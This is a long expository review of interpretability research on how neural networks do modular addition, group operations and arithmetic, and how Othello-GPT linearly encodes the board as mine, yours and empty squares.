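For nearly opposite numbers, cos(w(a−b)) is close to −1, so this term raises the score of the right answer where the pizza term fails. For 0 and 29 at frequency 1, the pizza factor is 0.03 and the new term's factor is almost 1, before the network weights them. Their sum depends less on a − b than the pizza term alone does, so it looks more like a clock.

Zhong and colleagues had found a term of the same form, which they called an "accompanying pizza". Their network was still 99.7 percent accurate without it, and they conjectured that weight decay had pruned it during training. The settings in the two studies fit that conjecture. Zhong and colleagues set weight decay to 2, while *Modular addition without black-boxes* used 0.01, which may have left the extra term stronger. Either way, a clock-like pattern in the logits does not prove that the network multiplied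 before its MLP layer.

### One template for both circuits

McCracken and colleagues made the first attempt to unify the two circuits, in May 2025. They modelled the input to each neuron in the first MLP layer as a wave in a plus a wave in b:

cos(w(a−s)) + cos(w(b−t))

Here s and t are shifts each neuron learns, and the neuron's output weight for candidate c is proportional to cos(w(c−s−t)). They called this a simple neuron. Its input contains no product of the two waves.

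Reordering the numbers shows how neurons with different frequencies are related. On the 12-hour clock, a wave of frequency 5 that peaks at 0 is next highest at 5 and 7, then at 2 and 10. If we count around the clock in steps of 5 instead of 1, these five numbers are neighbours and the wave has frequency 1. McCracken and colleagues called such a run of neighbours an approximate coset. An exact coset is a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by some factor of the modulus, such as 0, 4 and 8 on the clock. A wave of frequency 3 has the same value at all three.

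The Chinese Remainder Theorem uses exact cosets to recover a number from its remainders. Among the hours 0 to 11, only 7 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4. A network could in principle add modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately, then find the one hour that fits both results. The modulus 59 is prime, so it has no such factors. But each frequency can narrow the answer down to an approximate coset, and adding the scores from several frequencies picks out the number these sets have in common. McCracken and colleagues named this method the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

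Their logarithmic bound on the number of frequencies assumes that the network picks m of them at random and adds one cosine for each. The right answer then leads every rival by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2−2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Four frequencies are enough to get a lead of a tenth of m with a probability of one half when the modulus is 59, and eight are enough when it is a hundred times larger. The number of frequencies in the trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus, for MLPs and for transformers with uniform or learned attention.

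The experiment most relevant to the clock circuit replaced the neurons' actual inputs with fitted waves. The researchers allowed only simple neurons in the first layer, and the transformers kept their full accuracy under a wide range of training settings. This counts against the clock circuit, because simple neurons leave out any product that the attention heads have formed. It is not conclusive, because the researchers reported accuracy, which can stay the same even when the correct answer's margin over the wrong ones shrinks considerably. Transformers with more than one layer did need waves in a + b, but only after the first layer.

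At this stage the researchers still accepted that there were two circuits. They compared the general method to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, and wrote that networks could compute its features with "very different pizza or clock circuits".

### A pizza disc in the "clock" network

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a team made up of all five of these researchers and two others, dropped that concession. They argued that networks with uniform attention and networks with learned attention have the same circuit as well as the same general method.

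Their argument depends on the two shifts of a simple neuron. If every neuron has the same shift for a as for b, its input depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle. A plot of the inputs to all neurons of one frequency is then a flat disc, the same one that the pizza circuit's midpoints fill. If the two shifts are unrelated, the inputs keep a and b separate and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one direction around it for each number. A clock circuit's neurons would receive only the angle w(a+b), so their inputs would form a circle, which simple neurons cannot produce.

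To see which shape occurs, they downloaded networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and examined the inputs to a group of neurons that share one frequency. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In both the "pizza" and "clock" networks, two directions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance and the points formed a disc. For comparison, they trained an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. In that network, four directions each accounted for about 25 percent of the variance, as they do for a torus.

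They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs: transformers with uniform attention, transformers with learned attention, MLPs that add the embeddings, and MLPs that receive them side by side. For every neuron they recorded the input pair that activates it most, which lies on the line a = b if the two shifts are equal. In both kinds of transformer, most of these pairs lay on or near the line. In the side-by-side MLPs they were widely scattered. The researchers compared the distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero when two distributions match. The distance was 0.02 to 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer, and 0.17 to 0.21 between either kind and the side-by-side MLPs.

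A third test used Betti numbers, which count the separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows in a shape. The counts are 1, 0 and 0 for a disc, 1, 1 and 0 for a circle, and 1, 2 and 1 for a torus. Across 100 random seeds for each design and depth, the first layer of both kinds of transformer mostly gave a disc, and circles appeared only in later layers and in the logits. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

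### Whether the clock circuit ever occurs

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The paper's theorem cannot rule out the clock circuit, because it assumes that neurons are simple and that the shifts for a and b follow the same distribution. If attention had already multiplied the waves, the neurons would not be simple. The case against the clock therefore depends on how well simple neurons fit trained networks. They fit well in general, but the paper's appendix reports exceptions. With learned attention, some neurons in the first MLP layer receive a simple wave plus a wave in a + b at the same frequency, and the researchers describe attention as a weak non-linearity. The clock circuit also forms a wave in a + b before the MLP layer, so some multiplication does take place, although the pizza mechanism seems to account for most of the computation.

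The two kinds of transformer also still differ on Zhong and colleagues' measures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity on every combination of inputs and candidate answer, instead of the 100 sampled in the original study. The discrepancy between the two kinds was 0.77 on gradient symmetricity and 0.21 on distance irrelevance. They call these distances small, which is hard to reconcile with their own table, where the first counts as a "very strong difference". They are right that the scores overlap and that neither measure sorts every network correctly. This suggests that learned attention shifts networks along a scale rather than putting them in a separate class.

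The experimental conditions were also fairly narrow. All the experiments used modulus 59, and the networks were trained on 90 percent of the pairs, whereas Nanda and colleagues used modulus 113 and trained on 30 percent. The standard layer had 1,024 neurons, and Zhong and colleagues had found that greater width favours the pizza circuit. The principal component plot covers one frequency in one released clock network. The two unifying papers come from the same group, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

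Work from 2026 has not settled whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm or two. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, still cites them as qualitatively different mechanisms, but mainly examines whether training drives each neuron to a single frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* had explained single-frequency neurons as the outcome of a competition, won by the frequency with the largest and best-aligned starting weights. Memana proved that a ReLU neuron trained alone need not end up this way. From some starting weights it switches off, and from others it stays active on a single input pair. In both cases its strength can end up spread evenly over all the frequencies. This does not contradict the clean waves in wide networks, because one neuron cannot solve the task alone. But it does mean that researchers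 have to check for single-frequency neurons in each design.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained MLPs to add modulo 31 with many optimisers and other learning rules. Distance irrelevance was above 0.97 in every network that generalised, and they concluded that none used the pizza circuit. They also showed that a good fit to the clock formula is weak evidence for a clock, because the formula's waves still explained 81 percent of the variance in a set of perfect pizza logits they constructed. But high distance irrelevance does not establish that the networks used clocks either. These MLPs receive the two numbers side by side, and in networks with that design Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found high distance irrelevance along with a torus, rather than the clock's circle or the pizza's disc.

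The pizza circuit has held up. *Modular addition without black-boxes* explained how its neurons work, and its disc appears in more networks than Zhong and colleagues expected. But their claim that the two attention settings lead to two distinct algorithms is disputed.

### What counts as the same algorithm

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Zhong and colleagues explicitly defined the pizza circuit by its output, using the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| in the logits, whatever the details of the computation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues classify circuits by what the neurons receive. These criteria can give different results for the same network. In the main example from *Modular addition without black-boxes*, attention is uniform, so the neurons receive the sum of the two points, as in a pizza circuit, but the logits fit the clock formula better.

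McCracken and colleagues' description is more general than either. Both kinds of transformer turn numbers into waves at a few frequencies and choose the answer where the waves line up, so at this level they use the same algorithm. But this description excludes very little. It also covers the MLPs with a torus, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues accept this, arguing that the pizza disc is just a flattened torus. At the other extreme, two training runs of the same design never produce identical weights, so if we defined an algorithm by every weight, each network would have its own.

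The level of detail needed depends on what one wants to predict. The general description explains why a network gets pairs right that it never saw in training, but predicting which pairs it will get wrong after someone deletes one of its frequencies requires knowing whether its logits contain the pizza factor. Sager and colleagues' results show that finer details can matter too. They describe all their networks as using the same algorithm, but the equivalent of about 154 or about 254 of the 256 first-layer neurons took part, depending on the learning rule. The networks that used more neurons kept more of their accuracy when the researchers deleted neurons at random, while those that used fewer learned modular subtraction about twice as fast afterwards.

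## Whether the account of modular addition extends to other groups and to language models

All the networks in the clock and pizza dispute learned modular addition. Researchers have also asked whether networks use a similar method for other operations, and whether language models use it for arithmetic. In both cases, there is good evidence about how networks represent their inputs and answers, but weaker evidence about how they combine two inputs into one answer.

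### Shuffles as a group

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into another element of the set. The shuffles of three cards are a simple example. There are six, and we can label each by the order in which it leaves cards that start as ABC. Doing one shuffle after another amounts to a single shuffle. One shuffle changes nothing, and every shuffle has another that undoes it. (A group's rule must also give the same result however we bracket a longer sequence, as this one does.)

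The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113, because adding 0 changes nothing and adding 113 − a undoes adding a. Unlike with addition, the order of shuffles affects the result. If three cards start in the order ABC, swapping the top two and then the bottom two gives BCA, while swapping the bottom two first gives CAB.

### Group operations as matrix multiplication

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) claimed that networks learn any group operation with one general algorithm, of which the Fourier algorithm is a special case. The general algorithm uses representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For example, if the three cards sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each shuffle is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe.

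The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Turn the inputs a and b into matrices.
2. Multiply the two matrices.
3. For each candidate answer c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the diagonal entries.

The sum in step 3, called the trace, is largest when c is correct, because the matrices then multiply to the identity. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations by wa and wb, and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the Fourier algorithm's score. Each frequency corresponds to one irreducible representation, one that does not split into smaller representations.

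The main test was a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, trained on the 120 shuffles of five objects. Two irreducible representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in its logits: the sign representation, which records only whether a shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation, which represents each shuffle as a 4 × 4 matrix. Removing the standard representation's product matrix from the neuron activations raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, worse than the roughly 4.79 from random guessing. Replacing the neurons with the exact entries of the product matrices lowered the loss by 70 percent.

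Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern in seven groups, using both simple networks and transformers. But networks that differed only in their random seed often learned different representations. Chughtai's team called this weak universality, meaning that researchers can predict the family of solutions but not which one a particular network will learn.

Their evidence for step 2 has the same gap as the evidence for multiplication in the Fourier algorithm. The product matrix explained only 11.3 percent of the variance in the neurons that used the standard representation, while the separate matrices for a and b explained 76.7 percent. The experiments showed that the network needs the part that depends on the product, but they did not show how ReLU neurons compute it.

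### Coset circuits

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks of the same design on shuffles of five objects and 100 on shuffles of six. They explained the networks' computation using cosets, and found no evidence of matrix multiplication beyond the sign representation, where it only means multiplying 1s and −1s.

Two of the six shuffles of three cards, ABC and ACB, leave the top card in place. They form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. If we swap the top two cards and then apply each member of the subgroup, we get BAC and BCA, which form a coset. CAB and CBA form another. The subgroup and these two cosets sort the shuffles by which card ends up on top. If we apply each member of the subgroup first and then swap the top two cards, we get BAC and CAB instead, and cosets of this kind sort the shuffles by where card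 A ends up.

A neuron can use cosets to rule out answers. Suppose we shuffle three cards twice and want to know whether the top card ends up at the bottom. The first shuffle contributes 2, 0 or −2 to the neuron's input, depending on whether it moves the top card to the top, middle or bottom. The second contributes −2, 0 or 2, depending on whether the card it puts at the bottom came from the top, middle or bottom. These contributions cancel exactly when the two positions match, and so exactly when the top card ends up at the bottom.

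In every other case the sum is positive or negative. A positive sum activates the neuron, which then favours answers that do not take the top card to the bottom. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect the remaining mismatches. For five objects there are 25 combinations of starting and finishing positions, enough to identify every shuffle.

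In more than 99.2 percent of the neurons, the contributions varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, and in most of these they were almost constant within each coset. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks. Stander and colleagues also altered those networks in ways that should either break the proposed circuit or leave it intact:

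| Change to the networks | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.99% | 0.000002 |
| Exchange the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of both contributions | 100% | 0.000002 |
| Reverse the sign of the first contribution only | 0% | 22.4 |
| Add random noise with an average of 0 | 97.8% | 0.0017 |
| Add random noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 0.029 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | below 0.000000000001 |

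The last row is the most striking, because changing how neurons work would usually damage a trained network. The coset account predicts that the change should help, since a neuron that outputs absolute values detects every mismatch by itself. Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm does not predict this improvement.

### One structure behind both accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the network multiplies, and the coset account constrains the weights too little. In the card example, it would allow the values 5, 0.01 and 0 in place of 2, 0 and −2, with matching negatives for the second shuffle. Matching positions would still cancel, but some mismatches would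 give sums of only 0.01, too small to be much use.

Both teams missed a set of points that the representation's matrices merely rearrange, like the corners of the triangle. For five objects, the standard representation has five such points, evenly spaced in four dimensions. A complete circuit needs at least one neuron for every ordered pair of points, or at least 25 in total. Each input's contribution to a neuron depends only on what the shuffle does at one point, which makes it constant on cosets. It is also a weighted sum of the entries of the shuffle's matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues proved that any contribution with both properties must have this form.

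The coset account explains why a neuron's inputs take only a few distinct values. The representation account does not, because an arbitrary mixture of matrix entries could take many. It does explain why each neuron uses only one irreducible representation, which the coset account cannot, since a pattern that is constant on cosets can mix several. The combined account also explains why, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported, networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one whose matrices are the same size. The other representation's smallest set has ten points instead of five, so its circuit needs 100 neurons.

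To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues used each one to prove a minimum accuracy for a trained network without running it on every input. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far the correct answer's logit exceeds the next highest. It then bounds how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. On any input where the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must be right. An explanation that fits the weights more closely can guarantee a higher accuracy.

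The new explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on five objects. Calculating the guarantee took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. The explanation guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, many of which turned out to depart from it, for instance because some pairs of points had no neuron. The coset explanation alone guaranteed nothing for any network. This is weaker evidence against cosets than it sounds, because the result depends on how the informal explanation is turned into a proof, and Wu and colleagues accept that their choices may have been too pessimistic.

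They also repeated the coset interventions on a network they knew the coset explanation could not fit, and the results went in the same direction. Passing those tests therefore supports the coset explanation only modestly.

McCracken and colleagues propose that approximate cosets link shuffles to modular addition, though they leave universality across all groups as a conjecture. They also regard the coset circuits as refuting Chughtai and colleagues' universal algorithm, but the verdict should be more mixed. Chughtai and colleagues' claim that networks build their answers from a group's representations held, since Wu and colleagues found the same concentration in every network they examined. Chughtai and colleagues' account of the multiplication has been refined into one about pairs of points, which so far covers roughly half of the networks tested on one group. Stander and colleagues' claim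 to have completely reverse-engineered the networks has also been refined.

### Numbers on circles in language models

The claim that language models represent numbers on circles is easy to confuse with the claim that they add by combining those circles using the clock algorithm, the method the small network was thought to use.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, add two numbers from 0 to 99. Ordinary addition does not wrap around as modular addition does, but the last digit of a number repeats every 10 numbers. On a circle with a period of 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a point, so a number's position on the circle gives its last digit. The researchers modelled each number as a position on a straight line together with positions on circles of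 period 2, 5, 10 and 100, a combination they called a helix.

The main test replaced the vector for one of the numbers in a sum and measured how much the logit for the corresponding new answer rose. In GPT-J, it rose by up to 8.34 with the real vector, 7.21 with the helix approximation, and 6.13 with a general-purpose summary that had the same number of dimensions as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal relevance. The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on three other tasks, including integer division, so the model's representation of numbers probably has further structure. But the claim that language models represent numbers partly on circles, and use those circles to add, has held up well.

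The evidence for the clock algorithm is less direct. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two numbers' helices to the final position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the sum's helix as compelling evidence of the clock, but a model that stores numbers as helices might well store the sum as one however it calculated it. They acknowledged that they could not isolate the trigonometric step. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that even small networks do not naturally form clocks, so calling GPT-J's method a clock does little to establish how it adds.

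### A collection of heuristics

Four months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argued that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favour certain answers, rather than a single algorithm. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even.

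In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough to explain most of the model's arithmetic. Of these neurons, 91 percent matched types of rule that had been defined by hand. Disabling the neurons for one type lowered accuracy on problems where the rule applied by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent, and usually lowered it less on other problems.

Nikankin and colleagues consider circular features only a partial view of the mechanism. The two descriptions overlap. For example, the response of a neuron to even numbers can be described as a rule or as a wave with a period of 2. The disagreement is about whether the neurons work together as parts of one general procedure. Neither study settles this, so the claim that these models use the clock algorithm is disputed.

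### One adding mechanism for numbers, months and hours

A question such as "what month is six months after August?" is addition modulo 12, which makes it a more natural test of whether language models use the small network's method. Earlier work had found that language models represent the months on a circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B treats August as 8, calculates 6 + 8 = 14 in base 10, and then converts 14 to February. It does the same for weekdays and hours. The researchers had expected the model to move around the circle instead.

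They located the calculation by swapping small parts of the model's internal state between prompts. They could change the month or the number of months separately, with more than 95 percent success, just before the MLP at layer 18. They could not do so cleanly just after it, which suggests that the model had begun to combine the two. A circle for the answer month did not reliably appear at the final position until layers 22 to 25.

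The most informative test copied the internal state from a month question into an ordinary addition problem. If the model had calculated modulo 12, totals of 3 and 15 would have produced the same answer, since both mean March, but they produced different numbers. The model gave the predicted total in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never gave a month.

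The adding mechanism uses circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles only on ordinary addition, then used the probes to steer the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. However, they had to make the changes ten times stronger than the natural signal.

Within the layer 18 MLP, addition depends mostly on 28 neurons, 0.2 percent of the total. Disabling them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while disabling all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86 percent. The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each period, and the sum is the number consistent with every group's output, much as several frequencies together determine the answer in the small network.

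These neurons also come closer than earlier evidence to showing how a language model might multiply. Llama's neurons are gated, so each one multiplies two values computed from its input. In about 17 of the 28, one value depends on the month, day or hour and the other on the amount to be added. The neurons could therefore compute the kind of product the clock algorithm needs. But in ordinary addition both values depend on both numbers, and Feucht and colleagues do not show that the neurons follow the trigonometric identities.

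*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes this circuit as truly general and reliable, and argues that it gives grounds for trusting the model on new examples as long as the circuit controls the answer. That condition matters because the model answered only 82 percent of the month questions correctly even when adding no more than 12 months. When it answered incorrectly, as it did for twenty months after October, its internal state often contained the right total. The errors often arose when the model converted the total back into a month, a step that Feucht and colleagues did not analyse.

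## The linear board representation in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT has to keep track of many squares at once, whereas an addition network works out one answer for each input. Researchers can still calculate exactly what board state Othello-GPT should represent, and most of the later dispute has been about how the network encodes it.

### The game and the model

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, and Black moves first. A move must trap at least one opposing disc in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. All the trapped discs then flip to that colour. An occupied square never becomes empty again, but its disc can change colour many times. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with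 more discs wins.

The game is hard to follow from a list of moves because one move can flip discs several squares away, and which discs it flips depends on all the earlier flips.

Li and colleagues trained a transformer with eight layers and eight attention heads per layer. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) gives its size as 25.3 million parameters. The training data was 20 million games, written as lists of random legal moves, so there was no strategy to learn. The lists don't indicate that C4 and C5 are neighbours, or that there is a board.

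After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy had an error rate of 0.02 percent on games it had never seen. They also trained a version on championship games, of which they had only about 140,000, and it made illegal predictions 5.17 percent of the time. Most of the later tests used the version trained on random games.

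### A board that only nonlinear probes could read

Li and colleagues trained probes on each layer to classify every square as black, white or empty. The error rate of the linear probes never fell below 20 percent, and linear probes on an untrained network did only slightly worse, at about 27 percent. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer of neurons, which can compute more than a weighted sum, got the error rate down to 1.7 percent. On the untrained network they still had an error rate of about 25 percent, so their extra power does not explain the improvement.

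The researchers then changed one square of the encoded board, for example from white to black, by adjusting the network's activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe classified the square as the new colour. They repeated this at each later layer, because information about the original board would otherwise have carried through. If the edited board had eight legal moves, they compared those moves with the network's eight highest-scoring predictions, and counted the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them.

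Measured against the altered board's legal moves, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well on boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training data contained no such positions, so memorization cannot explain this result. In every later test that repeated this kind of edit, the encoded board again affected the network's moves.

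Li and colleagues also concluded that the representation seemed "nonlinear in an essential way". This was awkward for interpretability researchers, many of whom expected networks to represent properties as directions in activation space (the linear representation hypothesis). A nonlinear property is also harder to analyze, because researchers can't split it into contributions from each component, as they can with a linear property of the residual stream.

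### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda found the linear form by looking at individual neurons. Some fired on every other move. One responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on one player's turns, and to the opposite colours on the other's. This suggested that the network labels each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move.

For example, suppose a game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which flips D5, and White replies with C4, which flips D4. The disc on E5 stays black throughout, but each turn it switches between belonging to the player about to move and belonging to the opponent.

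| Position | Player to move | Colour of E5 | Label of E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | Black | Mine |
| After Black plays C5 | White | Black | Yours |
| After White plays C4 | Black | Black | Mine |

Suppose the network stores this label as one number, +1 for mine and −1 for yours. As the turn passes from Black to White and back, the number for the black disc on E5 is +1, −1 and +1, although the disc stays black. For the white disc on E4, it is −1, +1 and −1. A value of +1 therefore means black on Black's turn and white on White's turn.

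Adding a second number for the turn, +1 for Black and −1 for White, does not help a linear probe. Multiplying the two numbers would give +1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one, but a linear probe can compute only a weighted sum:

a × label + b × turn + c

A disc is black when the label and turn are both +1 or both −1. The scores for these two cases add up to 2c, because the other terms cancel. A disc is white when one is +1 and the other is −1, and those two scores also add up to 2c. Because the sums are equal, no choice of weights can put both black cases above a threshold and both white cases below it. The same obstacle arises in modular addition networks when they have to multiply two waves.

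If a researcher instead labels each square as mine, yours or empty, it no longer matters whose turn it is, and a linear probe can read the label directly. A nonlinear probe can also recover the colour by combining the label with whose turn it is. Nanda suspected that Li and colleagues' probes had done this, which would mean that the network's representation was linear and the probe performed the nonlinear step.

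In the paper that followed, Nanda and colleagues compared the two ways of labelling the squares on the network that Li and colleagues had released. These are the best accuracies across the layers:

| Method | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the most common state for that square and move number | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
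| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The linear probe that classified squares as mine, yours or empty was 90.9 percent accurate at the earliest point tested and more than 99 percent accurate in the later layers. A linear probe on an untrained network was at most 37 percent accurate.

Nanda and colleagues wrote that their results did not contradict Li and colleagues' earlier paper. This is true of the paper's measurements, since linear probes for black and white failed again. But the new results overturn its broader claim that the encoding has no simple linear form.

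Whether a representation looks linear therefore depends on which property a researcher looks for. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance between two objects. If a network that computed the force stored the squared distance linearly, its representation would look nonlinear to a researcher looking for distance. A failed linear probe shows only that the network does not encode the chosen labels linearly. In Othello, the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, although black and white seem the natural labels to a spectator.

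### Editing the board by adding a vector

The linear account also predicts a much simpler way to edit the board. Each linear probe has a direction in activation space for each possible state of its square, so adding that direction to the residual stream should change the encoded state:

x′ = x + αp

Here x is the residual stream, p is the direction for the desired state, and α sets the strength of the edit. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for a square at every layer to turn an opposing disc there into one of the current player's. They tested these edits on 1,000 cases, using the same measure as Li and colleagues.

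| Edit | Average errors per board |
|---|---|
| None | 2.72 |
| Gradual adjustment with a nonlinear probe | 0.12 |
| Adding a vector from a linear probe | 0.10 |

An average of 0.10 errors per board is one error in every ten boards. The vector edit also worked about as well as the nonlinear one for erasing a disc, a task Li and colleagues had not tried.

This result is stronger evidence about the form of the representation than the earlier edits were. A procedure that adjusts all the activations until a probe gives the desired answer might succeed by exploiting quirks of the probe. Adding a fixed vector is much less likely to do so. If the direction had merely correlated with the state of the square, adding it probably would not have made the network switch to the legal moves of the new board.

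However, the edit's effect depends on where it is made, and Nanda and colleagues had to edit multiple layers before the predictions changed to match. They suggested that later layers might still use information written by earlier ones, or might partly undo the edit. The experiment therefore shows that the network uses these directions, but not that it stores each square's state in only one place.

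### A baseline without flips

An accuracy of 99.6 percent can be misleading if much of the board is easy to predict. Suppose a network recorded who placed each disc but never updated the record when discs flipped. After the two opening moves above, the record would be wrong only about D4 and D5. It would become less accurate as the game went on, but a probe reading it would still do far better than chance, even though the network had not learned how discs flip, which is the main rule of the game.

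*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared probes on the released Othello-GPT network with classifiers that predicted the board from summaries of the moves, without using the network. Garg, an independent researcher who was not involved in the earlier Othello papers, ran the comparison on 1,000 new random games. The simplest summary contained only the move number and the position of the square. The next added information about the last few moves. The fullest recorded whether anyone had played on the square, which player had done so and how long ago, but did not simulate flips.

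| Method | Black, white, empty | Mine, theirs, empty |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Move number and position | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Recent moves added | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Full record of placements, no flips | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe on the network | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Nonlinear probe on the network | 0.892 | 0.985 |

Garg calls the accuracy of the chosen summary a floor. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves completely determine the board. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's score can be expressed as the share of the headroom it recovers:

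(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor for mine, theirs and empty is about 0.81, which leaves headroom of about 0.19. The linear probe is about 0.176 above the floor, so it recovers 92 percent of the headroom. The linear probe for black and white is below its own floor and scores −30 percent, so its accuracy of roughly 75 percent is no evidence that it decodes any information about flips.

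This check is stricter than a comparison with a random network or a table of common states, because it separates the difficult part of the task from the easy part. If the linear probe for mine and theirs had scored about 0.81, a simple record of placements would have explained the score, and the claim that Othello-GPT tracks the board would have been seriously weakened. Garg also used nonlinear classifiers for the floor, which gave it an advantage over the linear main probe. The claim that Othello-GPT encodes the board linearly, relative to the player about to move, has held.

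The floor depends on what the summary includes, and Garg notes that adding rough rules of thumb for flips would raise it and leave less headroom. The results may also understate what probes can recover, because Garg trained them on only about 4,700 positions per square. The nonlinear probe for black and white recovered 45 percent of the headroom, but Li and colleagues' more thoroughly trained version, with an error rate of 1.7 percent, would recover about 91 percent by the same formula. Like any probing result, Garg's complements the editing experiments but does not replace them.

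### Other models and other rules

Most of this evidence comes from a single trained network. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, also found a linear representation of opposing pieces that causally affects an Othello model's moves. They examined how the representation and its effect vary with layer depth and model complexity. Their results support the finding beyond one model size, although the models were all small transformers trained on Othello. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe the result as evidence that the deeper layers encode the board linearly.

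Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of models: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They trained each to predict Othello moves, both from scratch and from a version already trained on language. With the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1 percent of the time. Training on language first gave no consistent benefit and often made the models worse at Othello.

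Their main evidence about internal representations comes from comparing models. They learned a linear mapping from one model's final-layer activations to another's and measured how closely the mapped activations matched the second model's. The similarities ranged from 69 to 97 percent. They concluded that the models had learned similar board features, and called this stronger evidence than the earlier probes had provided.

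That conclusion goes too far. Two models could have similar activations because both track the board, or because both track the move number, the latest move or the record of placements that Garg used as a floor. The comparison also used models trained on only 20,000 games. On the random games, such models chose illegal moves between 24 and 38 percent of the time, so they probably did not all represent the board accurately. Yuan and Søgaard showed that many kinds of transformer can learn to make legal moves, but they did not test whether a linear probe can read "mine", "yours" and "empty" from each model's activations.

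In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) ran that test on networks trained with different rules. They kept the original eight-layer design and created three variants of the game. In one, a move flips only the outermost two trapped discs. In another, trapped discs disappear instead of flipping, and a player can move next to any disc of their own. The third keeps the normal rules but scrambles which token stands for which square.

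Linear probes for mine, yours and empty worked for each game, though less well in the early layers and in networks trained on two games at once. The variant with disappearing discs is especially informative because the network has to compute which squares have become empty again. In normal Othello, a square is empty exactly when nobody has played on it (apart from the four central squares), so a network can identify the empty squares from the list of moves alone.

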